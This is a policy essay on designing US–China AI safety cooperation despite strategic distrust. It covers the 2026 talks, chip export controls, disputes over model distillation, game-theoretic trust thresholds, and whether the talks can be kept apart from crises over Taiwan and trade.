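# Designing US–China AI safety cooperation that survives strategic distrust

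## Why does each government suspect the other's talk of AI safety?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments say the most advanced systems carry severe risks. In May 2026 their presidents, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, agreed in Beijing to open official talks on the subject. Those talks begin under strategic distrust, meaning that each government believes the other's stated aims conceal an attempt to gain a lasting advantage. Some American policymakers think China discusses AI safety to gain time and standing, while Chinese officials and commentators think Americans invoke it to hold China back.

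### The terms of the dispute

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass casualties or lost control over AI systems. One example would be a model that guided a terrorist group through making a biological weapon. Biased hiring software and AI-written fraud also do damage, but they are everyday harms that governments can deal with at home.

An AI model consists largely of a large set of numbers, called parameters, which developers adjust during training. Training takes compute, meaning specialised chips and the calculations run on them, and the chips that developers in both countries want most come from the American company Nvidia. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, keep the parameters of their best models private and sell access to the models' answers. Several Chinese companies instead release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download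 and run. Once people have downloaded copies of such a model, nobody can recall it, even if faults are discovered later.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains a weaker model to produce similar answers. The weaker model picks up some of the stronger one's abilities at a fraction of the cost. The developer needs only an ordinary customer account, not access to the stronger model's parameters. Companies commonly distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model against the competitor's terms of use.

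Track I refers to official talks between governments, and Track II to unofficial talks between experts. Track II has been much more active on AI. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing have held 14 rounds of talks since October 2019. Experts can speak freely in such meetings because they cannot commit anyone to anything.

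Track II participants also tend to come away more hopeful than officials. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat and a fellow at the research organisation GovAI, asked seven former US officials and six people active in Track II work to rate twelve possible topics for an official AI safety dialogue. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials, all of whom had attended official US–China dialogues, saw less chance of progress on nearly every topic. The evidence is weak, since it comes from thirteen people drawn mostly from one diplomat's contacts, but the difference is consistent with the history of official contact.

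### Official contact up to May 2026

American and Chinese officials first met for an intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. They discussed AI's risks, global governance and other shared concerns, according to Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the Tsinghua centre, in the report by Xiao and colleagues. Sun credits the meeting with making AI a standing item on the two governments' agenda.

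That assessment is generous, because Sun names no commitment that came out of Geneva, and no second meeting followed. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, found it remarkable that the two governments had then gone more than two years without an official conversation on AI. The Geneva meeting showed that officials could meet on the subject, but it did not give them a routine that could outlast one administration.

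The two countries' leaders continued to discuss AI in the meantime. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should always control nuclear weapons, and after Trump and Xi met in Busan in 2025, both sides said they would continue mutually beneficial cooperation in AI. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue, which both sides announced that month. Writing shortly before the September summit, Kimmel found few details of the planned dialogue.

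### The American suspicion

Kimmel describes a vocal camp in Washington that sees China itself as the greatest AI danger. The camp argues that a government that likes existing arrangements gains from talks that never finish, because drawn-out negotiations delay changes to those arrangements. The talks also let that government look like a responsible power and give it a reason to postpone binding rules, while it gives up very little.

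The camp also cites past agreements. During Xi's 2015 state visit to the United States, the two governments promised not to conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. Whether a theft broke the promise depended on its intent, which neither side trusted the other to judge. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, and reports that China's critics also point to slow, inadequate enforcement of its trade commitments.

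Another fear is that safety talks would give China access to technical knowledge about American models. Experts who discuss safety in any depth end up discussing how the best models behave and how to test them. Americans who believe that Chinese companies already extract abilities from American models through customer accounts are unlikely to want to share more. Disputes over distillation and chips add to this fear. It is not foolish, but because those disputes began outside the AI dialogue, a narrow enough agenda might address it.

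The charge of stalling is harder to test. Kimmel, who is sympathetic to some of the hawks' points, observes that both governments may have reasons to want to talk and do nothing. Xiao concedes that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda or specific objectives for the renewed dialogue by early September 2026. That silence could be a sign of stalling, but it could also mean that Beijing is unprepared, since Kimmel reports that both governments are at an early stage in forming their positions and recruiting experts.

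### The Chinese suspicion

The bluntest statements of the Chinese view appear in the *Global Times*, a state-backed newspaper. Its editorials are not government policy, but the ministries make similar complaints in drier language. In July 2026, its editorial *'Nuclear energy' or 'nuclear weapons'?* responded to a *New York Times* commentary which said Americans see advanced AI as something like nuclear weapons and the Chinese see it as something like nuclear energy. The editorial blamed a "technological Cold War mentality" for American controls on chip exports, tighter limits on access to frontier models and hostility to open-source software.

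On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed it. Within two days, the *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

The suspicion in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) had some basis. The Amodei essay it quotes called for safety but also proposed measures against China, which he expected to "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly". Chinese readers could see that aim stated openly. But someone may sincerely fear the technology and also prefer that their own country lead in it, and Amodei wrote that pacing AI across the world would require cooperation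 with China. He also runs a company and does not speak for the US government.

American politicians opposed a slowdown. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its competitive edge to China. The Chinese experts cited in Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026) thought that those who wanted to slow down and those who refused shared the aim of containing China. If both positions count as containment, no American position could count against the theory, so it is no longer a useful guide to American behaviour. The accusers do not always agree on the motive either. Two days later, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) attributed the same calls to a wish for market dominance, which is a charge against companies rather than a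 state.

Xie Hui (谢卉, 2026), an assistant researcher at the China Institute of International Studies, offers a more careful version in *中国AI威胁论* ("The 'China AI threat' theory"). Xie accepts that military uses of AI raise real dangers but asks that they be judged by a consistent test. Xie's example is a Reuters report on Chinese humanoid robots and their possible use in war. Xie notes that the same report found no evidence that China had deployed armed humanoids in active units, and mentioned that the US Army was exploring militarised humanoids too. Xie asks whether the risk depends on how people use a technology or on who owns it. If it depends on ownership, Xie argues, every Chinese advance is treated as a threat and used to justify restrictions, which can then be defended only by continuing to claim the threat. Xie adds that China has done its own safety work, including a governance framework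 first issued in September 2024 and revised in September 2025 and again in September 2026.

Xie shows that a safety argument loses credibility abroad when it applies to only one country's models. Part of the answer is that defence planners, in Beijing as in Washington, worry more about a rival's weapons than their own. Just before the Beijing summit, Xiao (2026) made a milder form of Xie's complaint in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, warning Washington against viewing every part of AI governance through "technological containment" and arguing for more cooperation.

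### One word for safety and security

Part of the problem is linguistic. English-speaking specialists usually distinguish AI safety, which concerns harm that a system may do through malfunction or misuse, from security, which concerns protection against hostile people and states. Chinese has one word for both, *anquan* (安全). Xie's essay uses *anquan* in its phrases for both AI safety and national security. Its subtitle accuses the West of practising exclusion in the name of *anquan*, and either "safety" or "security" would fit the argument there.

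In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable". An American official could take this to mean that models should resist misuse and obey the people who run them. But Kimmel points out that such words can also refer to protecting a country's own technology industry and its national security against foreign threats.

If a Chinese company used Claude, Anthropic's model, and Claude refused to help with weapons and stopped when its user told it to, it would be secure and controllable by the first meaning. It would fail by the second, however well it behaved, because an American company runs it and could withdraw it. A Chinese model with weak safeguards, running on Chinese chips, would fail by the first meaning and pass by the second. The second kind of worry already affects decisions. According to Xiao, Alibaba, one of China's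 largest technology companies, banned internal use of Claude after China's national vulnerability database reported what it described as a backdoor. If the two governments signed a pledge to keep AI "secure and controllable", American officials might expect tests for dangerous behaviour while Chinese officials cited the same pledge as grounds for replacing American suppliers, and neither side would be breaking it.

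The double meaning does not make Xi's words deceptive. In the same speech, by Xiao's account, Xi urged countries to prevent malicious use of AI and always keep it under human control, which is close to what American safety researchers ask for. Negotiators can resolve the ambiguity by writing down, in both languages, the behaviour they mean.

### Chips

Export controls are China's oldest and most concrete grievance. The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies lawfully get around part of the ban by renting remote access to the chips in data centres in other countries. In 2025 Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, introduced a bill to extend the controls to remote access, and the House has since passed it. Also in 2025, American investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company that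 supplies computing power to Chinese customers. The investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China.

On 4 June 2026, after the US Commerce Department moved to close what it saw as loopholes, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of abusing export controls "under the pretext of national security" (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026). The department went further on 16 November with a rule that requires overseas data centres serving companies from China and several other countries to identify who is using their machines (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). The rule also requires additional licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion.

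China responded in one day. The Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the Ministry of Commerce threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted with the rule, which it said departed from the consensus between the two presidents, but also asked for a return to consultation.

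The controls do slow Chinese companies. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But the US does little to hide the competitive aim of its chip policy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that it is important to stay ahead of China in AI. The controls damage safety talks indirectly, because Chinese officials see the government that invites them to discuss shared dangers also restricting their industry in the name of security, and this makes them suspicious of the invitation.

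### Distillation and Kimi K3

The distillation dispute affected American opinion somewhat as the chip controls had affected Chinese opinion. In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had distilled their models. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges between Chinese laboratories and Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, a figure that Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, repeated. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, repeated the accusation in a memorandum about "industrial-scale" campaigns by entities based mainly in China, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

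In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It came close enough to the best American models to cause, in Xiao's telling, a sense of shock in Silicon Valley, and the argument in Washington over distillation grew sharper. The exchanges that followed were quick:

| Date in 2026 | American step | Chinese answer |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Bessent threatens sanctions on Chinese AI developers | 27 July: the Ministry of Commerce alleges double standards and "AI hegemony" |
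| 8 September | Three US agencies issue a joint advisory on distillation | 9 September: the Foreign Ministry rejects "unfounded accusations"; the Ministry of Commerce threatens countermeasures |

US Treasury Secretary Bessent has threatened to sanction Chinese AI model makers but has not yet done so (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). He also said the administration would investigate whether Chinese developers had distilled American models (TechNews, *控中國竊取 AI 模型，貝森特：美擬調查且可能制裁*, 2026). A White House official went further, saying Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips as well as distillation, but Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, *White House*, 2026).

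China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the American claims had no factual basis. In a statement carried by Global Times' *China slams US' planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026), it pointed to how closely Chinese and American releases follow one another and said that many American companies distil Chinese models themselves.

In the September advisory, the National Security Agency, the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies thought this had happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", a phrase quoted in ABC News' *China hits back at US claims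 of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Being aware of the extraction is much less than directing it, and the agencies called even awareness only likely, but their wording still extends the dispute from companies to governments.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied that distillation is a common, neutral technique and that the United States wanted a monopoly on computing power. In the same statement, reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry repeated that China was willing to hold professional discussions on AI.

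Each side is partly right. Distillation is an ordinary method, as the ministry says, but that does not excuse the use of fraudulent accounts. Some of the better evidence on whether Chinese progress depends on distillation arrived in late November. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times, that Z.AI had missed its planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. This suggests that Z.AI was relying on American outputs to some extent. Yet in the same week Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times as large. If that holds up, Chinese engineers are responsible for a good share of the progress themselves.

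The two governments disagree about what kind of problem distillation is. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Kratsios presented it partly as a safety matter, arguing that it lets developers strip out the protections built into American models. The Chinese ministry calls it a technical and commercial issue that the Americans have politicised. If an American negotiator raised distillation as a safety concern, a Chinese counterpart could therefore take it for a trade complaint, even if both were acting in good faith.

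## How much trust does an agreement need?

Even if US and Chinese officials agreed on definitions and wrote a safety agreement that nobody could misread, each government would still have to decide whether to join while believing that the other wanted a lasting advantage over it. Scholars of international relations have studied that decision for decades, mostly as it applies to weapons, and their work suggests a rough way to compare AI proposals.

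### The security dilemma

States can end up in an arms race that none of them wants because of the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). No world authority enforces promises between states, so each looks after its own security, and many of the steps it takes make others less secure. Britain, for example, needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid coasts and cut off colonies, so other countries had reason to fear it whatever the British intended.

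Jervis sets out the problem with two simple games. In the stag hunt, hunters can trap a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each would rather have a share of the stag than a rabbit, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. A hunter who doubts the rest will therefore go after a rabbit. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by cheating a partner who cooperates, and if they play only once, cheating is the only rational choice. Two governments in a stag hunt need reassurance, but reassurance is useless in a prisoner's dilemma because each would cheat even if it were certain the other would cooperate.

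Suspicion can also keep officials from seeing the cooperative option. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia built one and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. He did not mention the possibility that neither would.

Jervis argues that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see what the other does. When Americans argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, its opponents thought the country's margin of safety was large enough to withstand a Soviet lead, while its supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. This disagreement could have persisted even if both sides had held identical views of Soviet intentions.

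### The trust threshold

The trust threshold is the lowest probability that the other side keeps its word at which joining an agreement is still worthwhile. Call that probability p. Let B be what a government gains if both sides comply, and L what it loses if it complies and the other side cheats, both measured against having no agreement. Joining pays when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

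p × B > (1 − p) × L

Rearranged, this means that p must exceed L/(B + L). The numbers in the table are invented.

| Invented agreement | B | L | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of accident reports | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| Limits on a powerful capability, without checks | 10 | 30 | 75% |
| The same limits, with checks that catch nine cheats in ten before they do harm | 10 | 3 | about 23% |

Without checks, the limits would bring more than twice the benefit of the accident reports, but a government would have to be fairly confident in its rival before accepting them. With good checks, the limits would require hardly more trust than the reports.

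The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to B. An agreement with a B of 0.4 and an L of 0.1 also has a threshold of 20%, although it is worth a tenth as much as the exchange of accident reports. A low threshold therefore shows that an agreement is safe to join, but not whether it is worth the trouble.

p is a forecast of conduct under one agreement, not a judgment of the other side's general aims, so strategic distrust lowers it much more for some promises than for others. An American official might think that China means to displace the United States and still be 90% sure that Beijing would answer a call about an AI-driven attack spreading through banks in both countries, because Beijing would want the attack stopped too.

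Nobody can observe p, and governments have misjudged it in both directions. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the US Secretary of State, told the Senate that any nation which thought the NATO treaty was aimed at it should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." On that reasoning a rival's fear counts as proof of its bad intentions, so p can only fall. Jervis also describes the opposite error, in which British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as an insecure man with limited grievances. They did so partly because of how they understood the origins of the First World War, and their attempts at conciliation helped to destroy Europe.

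### The temptation to cheat

The formula accounts for the fear of being cheated but not the temptation to cheat. A government could sign and then secretly carry on while the other side holds back. Suppose it gains T by doing so and, for simplicity, neither gains nor loses if both sides cheat. It then does better by keeping its word only if p exceeds L/(B − T + L). If T is 6, the threshold for the unchecked limits rises from 75% to 88%. Once T is as large as B, no amount of trust is enough, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

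Writers who favour restraint in AI usually argue that T is small because a race would endanger its winner. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives each side 5 units if neither races towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at every kind of intellectual work. If only one side races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. With those values, T is below 60%. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) similarly argues that, for superintelligence, T falls as a race becomes worse compared with mutual restraint, so even quite imperfect verification could support an agreement.

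The algebra is right, but it helps only if a government that holds back alone does not fare much worse than it would in a race. Someone who believes the first country to build superintelligence could dominate all others will set L very high and may well insist on near certainty.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates how much fear of catastrophe would offset a real temptation to cheat. If each side values winning the race at up to 1.5 times the present balance of power, and cheating first gives it at most a 75% chance of winning, then a perceived catastrophe risk of about 10% could be enough to keep both in an agreement. That result is sensitive to the value of winning. If keeping the agreement is worth 1 and both defeat and catastrophe are worth zero, cheating is worth 1.125 (75% of 1.5) before the risk of catastrophe is included,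 and a risk of 11% cancels the advantage. If winning is worth 2, the risk has to reach a third. Treasury Secretary Bessent's insistence on staying ahead of China suggests that at least some officials would value winning at the higher figure.

Each government has its own B, L and T, and an agreement needs both governments to pass their own thresholds. Suppose the accident reports had an L of 1 for the United States but 6 for China, because Chinese officials feared their reports would be used to argue for new sanctions. China's threshold would be 60%. If each side thought the other 50% likely to comply, the United States would join and China would not. A government that wants an agreement therefore has reason to reduce its rival's exposure as well as its own. Jervis recalls that around 1960 some American defence analysts thought both countries would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its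 missiles against attack, since a less vulnerable rival has less cause to act out of fear.

### Lowering the threshold

The safest course is to choose acts that benefit the country taking them even if the other side does nothing. Their L is zero or less, so their threshold is zero. For example, a government that makes its own companies test whether their models can help someone build a biological weapon protects its own citizens regardless of what its rival does. But a hostile government would have the same reason to require the tests, so requiring them is weak evidence of a government's intentions.

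Another method is to move in small reciprocal steps. Jervis, drawing on the strategist Thomas Schelling, recommends splitting one large transaction into a series of small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has kept its word before risking more. Cutting the unchecked limits into ten equal steps gives each step a B of 1 and an L of 3, which on its own would leave the threshold at 75%. But each side can stop if the other cheats, so it stands to gain 10 from a partner who complies throughout and to lose only 3 to one who cheats at the first step. This lowers the threshold for starting to about 23%, as checks did. The method works only if each side can tell after every step whether the other has cheated, and if no single step carries most of the danger.

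Small steps may also change p. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, sets out a theory of reassurance and applies it to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts at the end of the Cold War. In this theory, a state can show that it is trustworthy by taking a risk to cooperate that an untrustworthy state would not take. The first step has to be small enough for a well-meaning but nervous government to attempt, and large enough that a hostile one would rather cheat than take it. If the step is too small, a hostile government will take it as well, to win trust that it can exploit later. Kydd also argued that two states that want only security can always find suitable steps, however little they trust each other at the start.

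Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested that claim on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates. In each game, they secretly assigned each player either benign payoffs, which rewarded mutual cooperation most, or hostile ones, which rewarded cheating most. Players knew only the odds that their partner was benign, which were one in three, one in two or two in three. Each pair played two rounds. The second round was worth up to a dollar, and the stakes in the first ranged from a fifth of that amount to twice as much.

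Kydd's mechanism did operate. Benign pairs cooperated most in the second round when the first had been played for middling stakes. At the lowest stakes, fewer than 60% of cooperative first moves came from benign players, so cooperating was weak evidence of good intentions. At the highest stakes nearly 85% did, but fewer benign players were willing to risk one. Initial distrust still mattered a good deal. When players had a one-in-three chance of a benign partner, benign pairs ended in conflict 60% to 80% of the time, even at middling stakes. Students playing for a dollar are a poor stand-in for governments, but Yoder and Haynes had deliberately set terms that favoured cooperation, so the failures are evidence against Kydd's more hopeful claim. Washington and Beijing begin with little trust, so a well-chosen first step would improve the odds of cooperation but not make it likely.

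*Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* identifies another difficulty. If a government always responds in kind to cooperation and to breaches, a hostile rival has good reason to cooperate for now, so its cooperation is weaker evidence of its aims. This tradeoff may be worth accepting when the danger is catastrophic. If China reported AI accidents only to keep receiving American reports, the United States would still learn about the accidents. But a good record on accident reports would not prove that China would also honour limits on its most valuable systems.

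Making cheating visible lowers L, as the checks in the table do. It can also raise p, because a government that expects to be caught has less reason to cheat. Jervis adds that even perfect inspection cannot ensure that a state stays peaceful, although it can give warning. With AI, detection must come early enough to prevent harm. If inspectors discovered every breach, but only after a company had released a dangerous open-weight model that nobody could recall, L would still be 30.

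When an agreement consists of exchanging information, the recipient may use what it learns against the sender. The two sides can limit the potential harm by disclosing less detail, but this usually reduces the benefit too. If thinner reports cut L from 30 to 5 and B from 10 to 5, the threshold falls from 75% to 50%, but the exchange is worth only half as much when both sides are honest.

### Cooperation without strategic trust

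Several Chinese and American authors argued in 2026 that the two countries can cooperate on AI without first trusting each other. *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) called "strategic mutual trust" unrealistic and proposed limited technical cooperation to make miscalculation less likely. Shortly before the Beijing summit, Brookings fellow Kyle Chan told Ryan Hass in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* that reducing shared risks "does not require broad trust, strategic alignment, or compromise on national interests". Fred Teng, head of the America China Public Affairs Institute, told Lia Zhu (2026) in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* that such cooperation was self-protection rather than a concession.

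Their examples mostly fit the formula, because cheating would do the honest side little harm. Xiao and Chan both propose emergency communication channels. If nobody answers, the caller is about as well off as it would be without a channel. A false message could do more harm, but mainly if the recipient acted on it without checking. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao also suggests talks on terminology, which would reveal almost nothing, and joint or parallel exercises on AI failures. Parallel exercises need less trust than joint ones because each side can run its own and decide what to report.

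Chan's proposal for nonbinding safety guidelines has a low threshold for a less encouraging reason. Chan wants common guardrails so that criminals and terrorists cannot choose the laxer country's models. If only American companies followed the guidelines, they would bear some cost, but their models would still be harder to misuse, so L is small. B is doubtful, however, because companies could ignore the guidelines and an attacker needs only one lax model.

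It is harder to say how much trust is needed to share information about misuse. Chan's list includes examples of prompts people use to try to misuse AI systems. A prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat another's, so a dishonest recipient could exploit it. Sharing general descriptions of an attacker's methods would require much less trust than sharing working prompts. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) limit exposure by recommending a modest exchange of technical practices with no negotiated deal. They would exclude export controls and access to American models from the discussions.

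None of this applies to limits on the most powerful systems. Chan thinks neither government is likely to accept binding limits on military AI that might put it at a disadvantage. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun hopes that attention to common dangers will lead the two countries to see themselves as "co-risk bearers". A common danger raises B but does not by itself reduce L or T.

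These proposals can do without broad trust, but not always without trust altogether. Xiao urges the two countries to engage "even in the absence of trust", yet also calls trust essential for stability in the same essay. These statements are compatible if the first refers to confidence in the other country's strategic aims and the second to an expectation that it will behave predictably in a crisis. Some of that narrower expectation is always necessary, unless an action is worth taking whatever the other country does.

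Chinese officials may need more trust than American officials before they agree to cooperate. According to Xiao, Western security thinking holds that rules and transparency can gradually build trust, whereas Chinese diplomats more often treat trust as a precondition for cooperation and think formal cooperation on sensitive technology is not worth the risk when distrust is deep. This is a broad generalisation, and many hawks in Washington also want proof of good faith first. If it is even partly right, a first step that American negotiators see as having almost no downside could still require more trust than Beijing has.

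## Can AI safety talks be kept apart from Taiwan, trade and chips?

Building trust in small steps takes years, and the United States and China are bound to quarrel about something else in that time. Delinking means continuing talks on one subject despite disputes over others. Its opposite is linkage, in which a government makes cooperation on one subject conditional on the other side's conduct elsewhere.

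The two governments have already argued over whether climate talks can be kept apart from their other disputes. The Biden administration wanted to work with China on emissions while opposing it on trade, technology and Taiwan. When John Kerry, the American climate envoy, visited Tianjin in September 2021, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told him by video link that this could not last. Wang said the Americans hoped climate cooperation would be an oasis in the relationship, but an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later become desert too. He phrased this as a forecast, but it was also a warning, since Beijing would help decide whether the climate talks continued.

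### The talks that stopped

Eleven months later Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. On 5 August 2022 China's Foreign Ministry announced eight countermeasures. China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended climate talks and cooperation on drugs, cross-border crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal migrants. Kimmel groups this episode with two earlier crises that led to major pullbacks. China broke off another set of talks in 2024.

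| Crisis | What stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| May 1999: American aircraft in a NATO campaign bomb China's embassy in Belgrade, killing three people | China postpones military exchanges and arms-control talks and suspends a human rights dialogue | Defence talks in January 2000 |
| April 2001: an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collide near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot | The United States restricts military contacts | Defence talks in December 2002 |
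| August 2022: Pelosi visits Taiwan | China stops the eight kinds of talks and cooperation | Climate talks in November 2022, defence policy talks in January 2024 |
| July 2024: China objects to American arms sales to Taiwan | China halts arms-control talks after a single round | Not before Biden left office in January 2025 |

Calling off a meeting is a quick way for a government to show anger, and it does that government far less harm than sanctions or a military response would. The harm is smallest when the other side wanted the meeting more. In 1999 China broke off negotiations with the United States on joining the World Trade Organization, but it wanted membership, so it resumed them in September and had a deal by November. In 2022 its countermeasures included suspending climate talks but not trade talks, although climate change threatens China as much as anyone. If Chinese officials come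 to regard AI safety talks as a favour to Washington, those talks will be among the first that China suspends.

Suspending cooperation can also win concessions, which gives a government some reason to do it again. In November 2023, Washington lifted trade restrictions on a Chinese police forensic institute to get China to resume helping against fentanyl. It had blacklisted the institute over abuses in Xinjiang.

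Interruptions do most harm to a step-by-step approach. The table lists four in the 26 years from 1999 to 2024, or roughly a 15% chance each year. At that rate, an agreement with ten year-long steps would have about a one in five chance of being completed without a break. If each step took three months, the chance would be about two in three. Shorter steps clearly have better odds, even though real crises are not so regular and the table leaves out smaller breaks, such as China's suspensions of military exchanges over Taiwan arms sales in 2008 and 2010.

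### The work that lasted

Some cooperation between rivals has survived worse crises than the disputes over Taiwan, trade and chips. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate smallpox. An American, Donald Henderson, led the intensified campaign that began in 1967, when the disease was still killing about two million people a year. The Soviet Union gave well over a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States sent money and epidemiologists. The work continued through the Vietnam War and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

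The structure of the smallpox campaign helped to protect it. Each country contributed through the WHO rather than to its rival, and each dose of vaccine protected someone even if the other country broke its promises. Neither had to give up anything it valued. Both were also competing for influence in the poor countries where the disease persisted, so walking out would have been embarrassing. A vaccine was also of little use against the country that donated it, which is less true of AI safety work. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, gives the example of a test that measures how well a model can hack, which developers could also use to train it to hack.

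The smallpox campaign is a less comforting precedent than it first appears. While Soviet factories supplied vaccine, the Soviet military was secretly making the virus into a weapon, as Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the weapons programme, disclosed after defecting in 1992. The campaign still saved millions of lives, but the Americans learned nothing from two decades of successful cooperation about what the Soviet military was doing.

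The US–China science agreement has lasted longer. Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed it in January 1979 to set terms for joint research between government agencies. In one of its best-known results, a 1990s study of nearly 250,000 Chinese women showed that taking folic acid around the time of conception prevents many serious defects of the brain and spine. The agreement survived the Belgrade bombing, the EP-3 collision and the suspensions of 2022. It nearly ended over the research itself, when members of Congress argued that the work was helping China's military.

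The two governments extended the agreement for six months at a time, let it lapse in August 2024 and renewed it for five years that December. The new version covers only basic research and leaves out critical and emerging technologies, including AI. It also adds terms on sharing data, protecting researchers and settling disputes. For most of its history, the agreement survived because it was useful and dull, and because scientific agencies ran it. When that was no longer enough, negotiators saved it by removing the disputed subjects. Negotiators can't remove AI from AI safety talks, but they can leave out how to build more capable models.

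Research contacts on AI may be more durable than official ones. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes joint work on AI governance as resilient at a time when policy cooperation had collapsed. It also acknowledges that the research has had limited influence on policy, which may partly explain why neither government has stopped it.

### Chips and a summit in November 2026

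In the latest test, a dispute over chips and an agreement on military AI came within the same four days. On Monday 16 November, as Trump set off for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued its rule on Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres. Beijing protested the next day, hours before Trump was due to arrive, according to ChinaTechNews' *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). On Wednesday Xi called on Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more closely on AI. He and Trump met for an hour on Thursday and agreed, among other things, that humans should take part in major military decisions that use AI.

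So China did not drop AI from the agenda over the chip rule. One explanation is the friendship between Trump and Xi. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes hand-holding and a brief hug, and reports that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump told Xi that their countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge. If their friendship is why the talks survived, the talks could end when either man leaves office. Trump's party had also just lost ground in the midterm elections.

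Friendship cannot be the whole explanation, because much the same happened under Biden. Washington tightened its chip controls in October 2023, and a month later Biden and Xi agreed to the AI talks later held in Geneva. Beijing protests loudly against chip controls, but the crises that led to suspended talks involved Taiwan or deaths. Chinese officials may also have come to expect such moves. Trump often makes threats over technology before he meets Xi, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times.

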